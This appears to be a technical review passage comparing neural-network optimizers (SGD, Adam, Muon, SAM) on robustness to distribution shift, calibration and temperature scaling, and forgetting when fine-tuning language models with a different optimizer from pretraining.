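*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* by Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) is the largest comparison of optimizers under distribution shift, covering more than 20,000 models. Its twelve tasks include recognizing objects in photographs after training on other styles of picture, recognizing animals in images from new camera locations, and detecting toxic comments about different demographic groups. It compares three non-adaptive optimizers (SGD and two versions with momentum) with two adaptive ones (Adam and RMSProp). Adam behaves like SGD with momentum when its constant ε is very large, so Naganuma and colleagues tuned ε only within a range that kept Adam adaptive.

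A non-adaptive optimizer achieved the best accuracy on shifted data in 10 of the 12 tasks. Some margins were small, such as 89.6% versus 89.3% on PACS, which tests pictures in a new style. Others were larger, such as 80.1% versus 77.9% on photographs with swapped backgrounds and 60.1% versus 46.8% on toxic comments. However, the models were chosen by their accuracy on the shifted test data, which usually isn't possible in practice.

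A second analysis grouped the models into bins by their accuracy on ordinary data and compared momentum SGD with Adam within each bin. Among accurate models, momentum SGD did better on 11 of the 12 tasks. This helps rule out higher ordinary accuracy as the explanation, although the models are only loosely matched because the bins seem to be about ten percentage points wide.

The toxic-comment result conflicts with the earlier one from Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, in which Adam did much better than SGD on the worst group in the same dataset. The scores may not be exactly comparable, but tuning is a likely reason for the conflict, since a badly tuned optimizer can look like one that relies on spurious features. SGD had fitted the task poorly in the earlier experiment, whereas Naganuma and colleagues searched many settings for every optimizer and found similar accuracy on ordinary data.

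The clearest exception was Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour predicts its label in training and the relationship reverses in the test data. With a four-layer network, RMSProp reached 89% and Adam 74%, while no non-adaptive optimizer exceeded 41%. Naganuma and colleagues suggest that the adaptive methods memorized the training examples instead of learning the colour rule. Because some labels are deliberately wrong, they put the best possible accuracy from learning the true rule at 85%. RMSProp exceeded this, so selecting on test data may have picked a lucky run. With ResNet-20, momentum SGD scored 34% and Adam 31%, both worse than guessing.

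### Large learning rates

The learning rate, like the optimizer, can affect robustness. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report that high learning rates make networks rely less on spurious features, across several datasets, architectures and optimizers. The networks also become easier to compress and have sparser activations. They found that a high learning rate produced these properties together more consistently than other hyperparameters and regularization methods did.

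They emphasize training examples that contradict the spurious feature and that the network confidently gets wrong. With the usual classification loss, an example pushes up the score of its correct class with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives that class. A waterbird on land with *p* = 0.01 pushes with a strength of 0.99, as much as 99 waterbirds on water with *p* = 0.99 combined. Large steps may make a network rely too confidently on the background early on, so that the exceptions soon influence training strongly.

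Barsbey and colleagues also argue that high learning rates help on standard benchmarks partly because those benchmarks contain rare or hidden spurious correlations. If so, choosing each optimizer's learning rate by clean accuracy may not isolate the optimizer's effect on robustness. A better test would measure robustness at every learning rate and compare the optimizers' frontiers of clean accuracy and robustness.

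### Muon on damaged images and misspelled text

The studies from 2022 and 2023 didn't include Muon. Ruan and colleagues later compared it with Adam and SGD on two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-S. On two language models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (354 million), they compared it only with Adam, because SGD trains such models poorly. Every optimizer had the same training budget and its own tuned learning rate. "Adam" means AdamW in the image experiments, while the language models were trained without weight decay.

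The image classifiers were tested on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The language models were tested on held-out web text with letters added, deleted, swapped or mistyped. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The standard deviation across three seeds is in parentheses. GPT-2 Medium has none because it was trained only once.

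| Model and measure | Muon | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy (%) | 32.2 (0.2) | 28.5 (0.1) | 31.9 (0.1) |
| ViT-S, accuracy (%) | 55.8 (0.2) | 54.1 (0.3) | 49.2 (0.1) |
| GPT-2, perplexity | 37.9 (0.2) | 39.7 (0.2) | – |
| GPT-2 Medium, perplexity | 31.9 | 33.6 | – |

Muon had the best average in all four cases. It was also best on every type of corruption, except that SGD did slightly better with ResNet-18 on blurred and digitally distorted images. Muon's average lead over SGD with ResNet-18 was only 0.3 points.

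Ruan and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer of the transformers to reproduce the model's final scores, then measured the margin. In the final layer of ViT-S, the average margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. In GPT-2 Medium, the margin averaged over layers was nearly the same with Muon (−3.04) and Adam (−3.07). Negative margins are normal when many words could come next. The paper describes these measurements as margins on corrupted data in the main text but as margins on clean data in the appendix.

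Muon also produced hidden states that spanned more directions. In GPT-2, the effective rank averaged over layers was 16.00 with Muon and 11.12 with Adam, a gap of 44%. In GPT-2 Medium, the gap was only 5%, with 29.67 for Muon and 28.34 for Adam. In ViT-S, the effective rank was 6.88 with Muon, 3.39 with SGD and 1.86 with Adam. Adam's ViT-S was still five points more accurate on corrupted images than SGD's, so effective rank doesn't predict robustness in ViT-S.

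Ruan and colleagues interpret the higher rank as the reason Muon's features transfer better. They froze the image networks and trained a new linear classifier on satellite images, flowers, food and cars. Muon had the highest average in all eight combinations of network and dataset. Its lead over the next-best optimizer ranged from 0.1 to 1.7 points, and several leads were within the spread across seeds.

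All the weights of the language models were fine-tuned on three sets of instructions, using Adam regardless of the pretraining optimizer. The Muon-pretrained models had lower perplexity on all three sets at both model sizes. For example, GPT-2's perplexity on the Alpaca instructions was 15.1 with Muon pretraining and 16.3 without it, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8. Because the models were compared at matched budget, a lower pretraining loss could explain these gains.

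### A margin theorem at matched loss

Ruan and colleagues also prove a result in which the losses are equal. They consider a linear classifier for *m* groups of *n* classes each, such as dog breeds within the group of dogs. Each class has one noiseless input, which contains a feature shared by the group, with strength *a*, and a feature unique to the class, with strength *b*, where *a* ≤ *b*. The weights start at zero, and training uses infinitely small steps and no momentum.

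Because the problem is symmetric, two numbers describe the classifier's scores. One, *u*, measures how well it separates classes within a group, and the other, *v*, measures how well it separates the groups. The ratio ρ = *v*/*u* stays constant for Muon and for Adam (simplified to sign descent):

$$\rho_{\text{Muon}} = \sqrt{1+\frac{a^2 n}{b^2}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{Adam}} = 1+\frac{an}{b}.$$

Adam's ratio ρ is always higher than Muon's, so a larger share of what Adam learns goes toward telling groups apart. The closest competitor of any class is in its own group, so the margin equals *u*. At a fixed loss, a higher ρ therefore means a smaller margin. It also makes the singular values of the scores less equal, which lowers the effective rank. Gradient descent's ratio changes during training, but with many groups and classes it stays above Muon's until the loss is extremely small.

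With four groups of four classes, *a* = *b* = 1, and training stopped at a loss of 0.1, the ratio is 2.24 for Muon and 5 for Adam. Muon's margin is 4.10 and its effective rank is 11.0, compared with 3.47 and 5.4 for Adam. The two differ even though they have the same loss and both classify the data perfectly.

But the larger margin doesn't make Muon's classifier more robust in this example. The weights that separate two classes in the same group are larger in the same proportion as the margin, so the smallest input change that causes an error has a Euclidean length of 0.71 with both optimizers. Muon's classifier is somewhat more robust than Adam's when the group feature is weak. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 1, the smallest such change has a length of 0.60 for Adam and 0.71 for Muon. Muon's margin is provably larger in both cases, so the theorem alone can't explain robustness to corrupted inputs.

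### How much of the gain is left at equal clean performance

The theorem compares models at equal loss, but the experiments with Muon don't, and their robustness table doesn't include clean accuracy or perplexity. On misspelled text, the perplexities of 37.9 and 39.7 correspond to a difference in loss of about 0.05. The gap between Adam and Muon on clean text was larger in the earlier comparisons by Zhang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. If Muon's GPT-2 also had a loss 0.05 lower on clean text, then misspellings harmed both models equally and Muon's features are no more robust than Adam's. Comparing the Muon model with Adam checkpoints at the same clean loss would settle this.

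The evidence that SGD gives more robust networks than Adam is stronger, because lower clean error can't explain SGD's advantage. In the study by Ma and colleagues, clean accuracy was usually slightly higher with Adam, and the differences in accuracy under attack were many times larger than the differences in clean accuracy. They matched the networks approximately on accuracy, not on loss.

### Which rankings recur

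Three studies found that SGD outperformed Adam in convolutional networks. Ma and colleagues found this in small networks, Naganuma and colleagues in most of their ResNet-50 tasks, and Ruan and colleagues in ResNet-18 models, where SGD was 3.4 points more accurate on corrupted images.

The order reversed with ViT-S, but Adam isn't always better with transformers. Momentum SGD was slightly more accurate than Adam with a vision transformer on PACS (91.8% versus 91.3%), and its advantage was larger on two text datasets with DistilBERT, a pretrained language model. SGD was also slightly better under strong noise and adversarial attack when Ma and colleagues trained a new classifier on top of a frozen vision transformer. ViT-S, in contrast, started from random weights, and SGD is known to train transformers poorly from scratch. SGD's low accuracy on corrupted images with ViT-S may therefore reflect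 lower accuracy on all images.

Muon kept its lead over Adam in both kinds of image network and both sizes of language model, but only at matched budget and only on corrupted inputs. Ruan and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks on images, so it is unclear whether Muon shares Adam's weakness to them. No optimizer is consistently best with spurious features, since in the added-pixel experiment, whether SGD or Muon did better depended on the pixel's brightness.

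## Calibration

A network's confidence is useful if it shows which answers to doubt. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives its top answer. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. It is overconfident if it is right less often than its confidence implies.

### Expected calibration error

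The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into *M* bins by confidence and takes a weighted average of the gaps between accuracy and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|,$$

where bin *m* holds *n*ₘ of the *n* answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, and gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.05.

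The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the model had got 70 of the second group right, the ECE would be 0.10 with two bins. With a single wide bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, so the ECE would be zero. Bins with very few answers inflate the ECE, because accuracy differs from confidence by chance. In a bin of 100 answers, even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected gap of about 0.03 at 80% confidence and about 0.02 at 95%, so this error is larger for less accurate models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that changing the number of bins could reverse whether more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated.

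Two models can also have the same accuracy and log loss but different ECEs. Suppose model A answers every yes-or-no question with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Model B answers the easier half of the questions with 99.8% confidence and is right on 95% of them, and answers the harder half with 78% confidence and is right on 65%. Both models have an accuracy of 80% and a log loss of about 0.50, but the ECE is zero for A and about 0.09 for B. Separating easy questions from hard ones lowers B's log loss by about as much as overconfidence raises it. Because miscalibration is part of the loss, matching models on held-out loss is an awkward way to compare their calibration.

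### Why training makes classifiers overconfident

The softmax function turns a classifier's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. After a network has fitted its training examples, training can lower the loss further by enlarging the logits. This also raises the network's confidence on new examples, including the ones it gets wrong.

Suppose a two-class network classifies all of its training examples correctly but only 80% of test examples, and its top answer always leads the other by *m* in logits. The training loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which keeps falling as *m* grows, but the test loss is lowest when the network's confidence is 80%.

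| Lead *m* | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 80.0% | 0.223 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 | 0.649 | 0.153 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 1.007 | 0.193 |

Training length, learning rate and weight decay determine how far *m* grows. In a linear model under gradient descent, the gradient on the logits shrinks as confidence rises, so late in training, doubling either the number of steps or the learning rate adds only about 0.69 to *m*. Sign descent and Muon take steps that don't shrink with the gradient, so at a fixed learning rate *m* grows in proportion to the number of steps. Weight decay stops the growth when it shrinks the weights as fast as the loss updates increase them. With gradient descent and one training input of length one, confidence on that input settles at about 84% for a weight decay of λ = 0.1 and 99.5% for λ = 0.001.

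Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained 110-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Increasing weight decay kept lowering the expected calibration error (ECE) well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. In another run, they cut the learning rate tenfold after 250 epochs. The test log loss soon began to rise, but the test error still fell from 29% to 27%. The network's probability estimates were getting worse even as it classified more images correctly, so choosing a checkpoint by accuracy can favour an overconfident one. Deeper and wider networks were also more overconfident, though Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that any of these factors is the cause.

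### Temperature scaling

If the logits are too large, temperature scaling should fix the problem. It divides them all by a single number, the temperature *T*, chosen to minimize log loss on held-out data. The top answer never changes, so accuracy stays the same. For model B, *T* = 2.07 restores confidences of 95% and 65%. Its ECE drops to zero and its log loss to 0.42, while model A's log loss stays at 0.50.

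Guo and colleagues found that dividing the logits by a single fitted temperature removed most of the miscalibration in image classifiers. Expected calibration error fell from 0.165 to 0.013 for a ResNet on CIFAR-100 and from 0.055 to 0.019 for a ResNet on ImageNet. Fitting a separate factor for each class gave almost the same result.

Temperature scaling also helps to explain differences between optimizers. If a difference in ECE disappears once each model has its own fitted temperature, it was a difference in the scale of the logits. If it remains, the cause is something that rescaling the logits can't correct, such as how the model ranks cases by confidence. For example, suppose a model is 90% confident on questions it gets right 70% of the time, and 70% confident on an equal number that it gets right 90% of the time. No temperature can bring its ECE below 0.10, provided the two groups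 stay in separate bins.

*OrthoGrad Improves Neural Calibration* (2025) has a clear example of optimizers differing in logit scale. OrthoGrad removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights, which would only rescale them. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 0.168 with SGD and 0.161 with OrthoGrad, and 0.015 with both after temperature scaling. SGD needed a slightly higher temperature (2.80 versus 2.66), as one would expect if its logits had grown more. The paper presents the lower temperature as a sign that OrthoGrad finds better calibrated models, but OrthoGrad would not improve the ECE for anyone who already applies temperature scaling.

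### Newer architectures

The results from 2017 suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks became larger and more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several recent families, including vision transformers and the BiT models, were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Within a family, larger models were usually slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones.

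Some differences between families remained after temperature scaling, so logit scale alone didn't explain them. Neither did the amount of pretraining data. One BiT model had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Longer pretraining made BiT models more accurate but worse calibrated, which is consistent with the account of growing logits. Minderer and colleagues conclude that architecture is a major influence on calibration. But they compared existing families rather than optimizers, so their results don't show how much of a family's calibration comes from its optimizer.

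To see how much such differences matter in practice, they also compared two BiT models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower, in a setting where the model can decline to answer when its confidence is low. The more accurate model was the better choice unless it declined more than about 70% of cases.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Of the optimizers, SAM has the largest effect on calibration. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares it with SGD and AdamW. The table gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling for three networks trained on ImageNet and one trained on CIFAR-10.

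| Network | Optimizer | Accuracy (%) | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SGD | 77.0 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| ResNet-50 | SAM | 77.3 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| ViT-S/32 | AdamW | 65.0 | 0.091 | 0.026 |
| ViT-S/32 | SAM | 69.2 | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| ViT-S/16 | AdamW | 71.4 | 0.097 | 0.037 |
| ViT-S/16 | SAM | 75.4 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 95.8 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SAM | 96.9 | 0.009 | 0.005 |

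Temperature scaling removed roughly 65% to 85% of SAM's advantage, so most of it was in the scale of the logits. On CIFAR-10, the remaining gap is several times larger than the spread across three seeds would explain. The ImageNet results don't include a spread. With ResNet-50, where the accuracies are closest, the remaining gap is 0.003, which may be chance. In the other three comparisons, SAM was also more accurate by 1 to 4 points, so its better ranking of cases may be part of a general improvement. SAM also computes two gradients per step, so it uses about twice the computation for the same number of steps.

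The choice of optimizer may matter more in practice when the inputs change, because a temperature fitted on clean images may not suit damaged ones. On ImageNet photographs with added impulse noise, ResNet-50 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.173 when trained with SGD and 0.069 when trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM).

Tan and colleagues explain the effect through the probability *p* that the network gives the right answer. SAM's uphill move lowers this probability to some *p̃*. Under a condition on the curvature, they prove for a single example that

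$$\tilde\ell \;\ge\; \ell - \lambda H(p) + H(\tilde p), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\tilde p}{1-p},$$

where ℓ and ℓ̃ are the losses before and after the move, and *H* is the binary entropy, which is largest at *p* = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Here λ is a weight on the entropy and not weight decay. Lowering ℓ̃ therefore also pushes down an expression that rewards uncertainty. If the move lowers *p* by 5%, λ is 1.05 at *p* = 0.5 and 1.95 at *p* = 0.95, so the reward is stronger where the network is more confident. This is plausible, but the inequality doesn't show how large the effect is in a real network.

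The results also complicate Minderer and colleagues' conclusion about architecture. Tan and colleagues trained vision transformers from scratch with AdamW, and these were much worse calibrated than their ResNet. With SAM, the difference in calibration between ViT-S/16 and the ResNet almost disappeared.

### SGD, AdamW and Muon

*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika et al., 2026) compares four optimizers on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps with three seeds. The test results are from the step with the lowest validation loss. The last column of the table is the ECE divided by the error rate, and standard deviations are in parentheses.

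| Optimizer | Test accuracy (%) | Test ECE | ECE / error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2 (1.2) | 0.081 (0.021) | 0.33 |
| AdamW | 80.7 (0.4) | 0.061 (0.007) | 0.32 |
| Muon | 80.3 (0.3) | 0.065 (0.016) | 0.33 |
| SAM | 85.0 (0.3) | 0.020 (0.005) | 0.13 |

AdamW and Muon had nearly equal accuracy and ECE. SGD's ECE was higher, but by about the same proportion as its error rate, so this experiment gives no good evidence that the three optimizers differ in calibration apart from accuracy. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss also leaves out much of the late growth in the logits, when Muon's fixed-size steps would be expected to matter. SAM does stand out as better calibrated, but Morosini and colleagues did not use temperature scaling, so it is unclear whether its advantage came from the scale of the logits.

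Morosini and colleagues nevertheless describe Muon as severely overconfident on test data, partly because in a smaller network its ECE fell almost to zero on the training data but stayed high on the test data. But once a network classifies every training example correctly, its training ECE equals one minus its average confidence. A training ECE near zero therefore means that the logits have become large, and is not evidence of good calibration on new data.

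They also prove that the ECE is at most (*K* − 1) times the average of e⁻ᵐ, where *K* is the number of classes and *m* is the right answer's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The bound is informative for training data that the network has fitted. On test data, e⁻ᵐ is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so with ten classes and 80% accuracy the bound is at least 1.8, which is uninformative because the ECE can never exceed 1.

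Sharpness doesn't reliably indicate calibration across optimizers. In the smaller network, the correlation between sharpness and test ECE during training was 0.97 for SGD and 0.98 for SAM, but 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon.

Changing the loss function had as large an effect as changing the optimizer. When Morosini and colleagues added terms that encourage a secure margin between classes under small changes to the image, Muon's ECE fell from 0.065 to 0.019, about the same as SAM's. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, lowered SGD's ECE from 0.081 to 0.029 but raised SAM's from 0.020 to 0.089. The optimizer alone is therefore not enough to predict which of these networks is overconfident.

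### Language models

None of these optimizer comparisons includes a language model, and Morosini and colleagues name language models as a natural next step. The mechanism should work differently in pretraining, where most of the text is new to the model, so the training loss is close to the held-out loss. Making all the logits too large would raise both losses, and the gradient would correct it. The fitted temperature for next-token predictions should therefore be close to 1 with both AdamW and Muon, although a model could still be overconfident about particular topics. Fine-tuning for several passes over a small dataset recreates the conditions that make image classifiers overconfident.

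Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can cause overconfidence in another way. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and these probabilities are correct. It is right 52% of the time if it samples answers at these rates, but 60% of the time if it always gives the first answer. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 100%, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

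In practice, training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and a penalty strength of 0.1, the best probability for the first answer is 92%. The same calculation turns an accurate 80% into 99.9%. A temperature of about 5.6 would bring these back to roughly 61% and 79%, so in this idealized case rescaling the logits corrects nearly all of the miscalibration. The calculation describes the best possible policy, which is the same for every optimizer, but the optimizer and learning rate could affect how close a model gets to it before training stops.

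## Fine-tuning with the same or a different optimizer

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, which depend on the optimizer used in pretraining. GPT-2-size models trained with Muon have more even spectra and denser activations than models trained with AdamW. If these differences affect how easily further training damages a model, the best optimizer for fine-tuning could depend on which one was used for pretraining.

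The developers of Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter language model trained with Muon, raised this question in 2025. According to *MuonAll* (2025), they found Muon about as good as AdamW for fine-tuning a public model, and called the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers an open problem. But Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, describe the Moonlight results as showing that switching optimizers in either direction hurts performance. The question matters in practice because most public models were trained with Adam or AdamW.

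### Learning and forgetting in GPT-2

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* tested this with its two GPT-2-small models, one pretrained with AdamW and one with Muon. The researchers fine-tuned each model with AdamW, Muon and SGD on three datasets: MetaMathQA (mathematics problems), Alpaca (instructions) and Magicoder (programming). They tried four or five learning rates per dataset and, at several checkpoints in each run, measured the loss on the new task and the loss on held-out web text. A rise in the web-text loss is forgetting. They then compared the optimizers' frontiers.

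In all six combinations of pretrained model and dataset, fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer, whether AdamW or Muon, led to the least forgetting at the same task loss. The researchers call this pattern optimizer-model consistency. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the tasks reasonably well but forgot much more.

The frontiers combine results from different learning rates and checkpoints rather than repeated seeds, so it is hard to tell how much they would vary by chance. If AdamW and Muon were equally good, six independent comparisons would all favour the pretraining optimizer only 1.6% of the time. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since each pretrained model is used in three of them, but chance still seems an unlikely explanation.

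The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a public 7-billion-parameter model pretrained with AdamW, on MetaMathQA. AdamW again gave a better tradeoff than Muon, this time between accuracy on mathematics and accuracy on general benchmarks. They had no Muon-pretrained model of a suitable size, so this experiment can't distinguish an advantage of using the same optimizer twice from a general advantage of AdamW in fine-tuning.

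### Low-rank adapters and the choice of learning rate

Many people fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of changing all the weights. LoRA freezes a pretrained matrix *W*₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + c\,BA.$$

Here *c* is a fixed scale, and *B* and *A* share a small inner dimension *r*, called the rank. For a 768-by-768 matrix and *r* = 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, about 2% as many.

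Biderman and colleagues concluded in 2024 that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* found, for every LoRA checkpoint, a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. The two findings are compatible because Biderman and colleagues compared each method only at its best learning rate for the new task.

Suppose that at its best learning rate, full fine-tuning reaches a task loss of 1.00 and raises the old loss by 0.20, while LoRA reaches 1.10 and raises it by 0.12. LoRA then learns less and forgets less. But full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might reach 1.08 and raise the old loss by 0.10, which is better than LoRA on both measures. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* reproduced the earlier finding when it kept only the best learning rate for each method. It also found that LoRA's frontier generally improved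 as the rank increased. LoRA still saves a lot of memory, but lowering the learning rate can limit forgetting without a low rank.

### Why the same optimizer might forget less

The proposed explanation starts with the pretraining loss near the pretrained weights θ₀. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δθ, a second-order expansion gives

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta_0+\Delta\theta) \approx L_{\text{pre}}(\theta_0) + \nabla L_{\text{pre}}(\theta_0)^\top \Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta,$$

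where *H* is the Hessian. The gradient should be close to zero at the end of pretraining, so the middle term drops out. Forgetting then depends on how sharply the old loss curves in the direction of the update.

For a model with 123 million weights, the Hessian has about 10¹⁶ entries, so the derivation simplifies it. It treats each layer separately and replaces the Hessian with an average of products of gradients, known as the Fisher information. For a layer that computes *y* = *Wx*, the gradient is δ*x*ᵀ, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to *y*. The derivation assumes that δ and *x* can be averaged separately, and then drops the part that depends on δ. This leaves

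$$\text{forgetting} \;\propto\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W x\|_2^2,$$

where the average is over the layer's inputs on pretraining data. In other words, an update causes forgetting to the extent that it changes the layer's outputs on old text.

Fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so the derivation treats the new task's loss as a linear function of Δ*W*. The best update lowers that loss by a given amount while changing the old outputs as little as possible. The induced norms from the discussion of sparse activations provide a limit on the change:

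$$\|\Delta W x\|_\beta \le \|\Delta W\|_{\alpha,\beta}\,\|x\|_\alpha.$$

In a layer with four inputs and one output, Adam tends to change all four weights by similar amounts, for example 0.1 each. With one output, Muon scales the gradient to a fixed length, so its update can fall almost entirely on one weight, as in (0.2, 0, 0, 0). Both updates have a Euclidean length of 0.2. The table shows how much each update changes the output for two old inputs of equal length.

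| Old input | Even update | Concentrated update |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Dense, (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Models pretrained with AdamW have sparser activations, and Adam's even updates have a smaller worst-case effect on sparse inputs. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* builds on this idea to prove that, under four assumptions, fine-tuning with an optimizer whose input norm α matches the pretraining optimizer's causes the least forgetting for a given amount of progress on the new task, up to a constant factor. LoRA generally can't produce an update of the right shape. The theorem also suggests that optimizers related to Adam, such as sign descent, should suit AdamW models, but the fine-tuning experiments used only AdamW, Muon and SGD.

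The most important assumption is that the pretraining optimizer makes the activations small in its own norm, because no other part of the argument involves the pretraining optimizer. For AdamW, the sum of the absolute activations must stay within a constant factor of their Euclidean length, however wide the layer is. If 768 inputs are equally active, the sum is about 28 times the length. The assumption therefore requires activations to be concentrated in a few neurons, but the experiments support only the weaker claim that AdamW's activations are sparser than Muon's. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption may be "slightly strong".

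They also assume that the inequality is close to an equality, so that the worst case is typical, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose the active entry of the sparse input is equally likely to be any of the four. The even update always changes the output by 0.2, while the concentrated one changes it by 0.4 a quarter of the time and otherwise not at all. The mean squared change is 0.04 for both, so the predicted forgetting is the same. In general, the forgetting formula depends on the old inputs only through the average of *xx*ᵀ, and sparse and dense inputs can have the same average. In this theory, sparsity therefore affects forgetting only if fine-tuning updates tend to line up with the old inputs.

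The theorem is also narrower than the experimental claim. As printed, it compares the chosen optimizer only with optimizers whose output norm β is at most 2. Adam's β is infinite, so the theorem doesn't establish that Muon forgets less than Adam on a Muon-pretrained model.

### The mismatch in larger models

Qu and colleagues reproduced the mismatch with two language models of 561 million parameters, pretrained on about 11 billion tokens. They fine-tuned both on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, using both full fine-tuning and rank-8 LoRA. The table gives the best validation perplexity from a sweep over learning rates, averaged over three seeds.

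| Fine-tuning method | Muon-pretrained | Adam-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Full, Muon | 14.38 | 15.13 |
| Full, Adam | 14.84 | 14.95 |
| LoRA, Muon | 14.44 | 15.23 |
| LoRA, Adam | 14.72 | 15.18 |

With full fine-tuning, the pretraining optimizer was better in both columns. Each optimizer's best learning rate was also lower on the model pretrained with the other optimizer, falling from 0.03 to 0.009 for Adam and from 0.9 to 0.5 for Muon. Since 0.9 was the highest rate in the sweep, the results may slightly understate Muon's lead on the Muon-pretrained model.

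Qu and colleagues infer that models tolerate less change when fine-tuning uses a different optimizer from pretraining, so limiting the change should help. They report that LoRA reduced the gap between optimizers by 39% on the Muon-pretrained model and by 78% on the Adam-pretrained one. But on the Adam-pretrained model, LoRA made results worse with both optimizers, and the gap narrowed because Adam's results worsened more. LoRA improved results with the switched optimizer only on the Muon-pretrained model, where Adam's perplexity fell from 14.84 to 14.72.

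They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on mathematics and code. To measure forgetting, they tested the mathematics models on five commonsense benchmarks where full fine-tuning had noticeably reduced performance. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Commonsense, after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 63.5 |
| Full, Adam | 61.7 | 35.6 | 56.8 |
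| Full, Muon | 57.4 | 34.4 | 55.4 |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.6 | 27.9 | 57.7 |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.6 | 29.5 | 56.9 |

With full fine-tuning, Muon learned less mathematics than Adam and forgot more, so better learning does not explain its extra forgetting. LoRA eliminated the gap in mathematics, about half by raising Muon's score and half by lowering Adam's. On code, LoRA lowered Adam's score by nearly eight points and Muon's by nearly five.

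With Adam, LoRA learned less mathematics than full fine-tuning and forgot less, as Biderman and colleagues had found, but with Muon it learned more and still forgot less. LoRA may therefore be more useful when the fine-tuning optimizer differs from the pretraining one. However, this comparison used only one learning rate per method, and full fine-tuning with Muon might also have forgotten less at a lower rate.

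The gaps were smaller in other models. With T5-Base, a text model pretrained with a variant of Adam, full fine-tuning with Adam beat Muon by an average of 0.4 points over five language tasks. With CLIP, an image model pretrained with Adam, it beat Muon by an average of 0.5 points over six image tasks. With LoRA, Muon was slightly ahead on both models, but LoRA lowered CLIP's average accuracy by about two points. Qu and colleagues estimate that LoRA reduced Adam's lead over Muon by 0.72 percentage points across all the tasks (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.04).

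### Whether the size or the direction of the update matters

Muon might do more damage because it moves the weights further. In full fine-tuning on mathematics and code, Qu and colleagues found that Muon moved the weights 5.6 to 7.4 times as far from their pretrained values as Adam did, measured by cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity). In training for commonsense tasks, Muon moved the weights less than Adam did, and the two optimizers performed equally well.

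The frontiers in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* include lower learning rates, and the pretraining optimizer still did better. A lower rate should remove the mismatch if the size of the update were the only cause, so this result suggests that the direction of the update matters too, at least in GPT-2-small.

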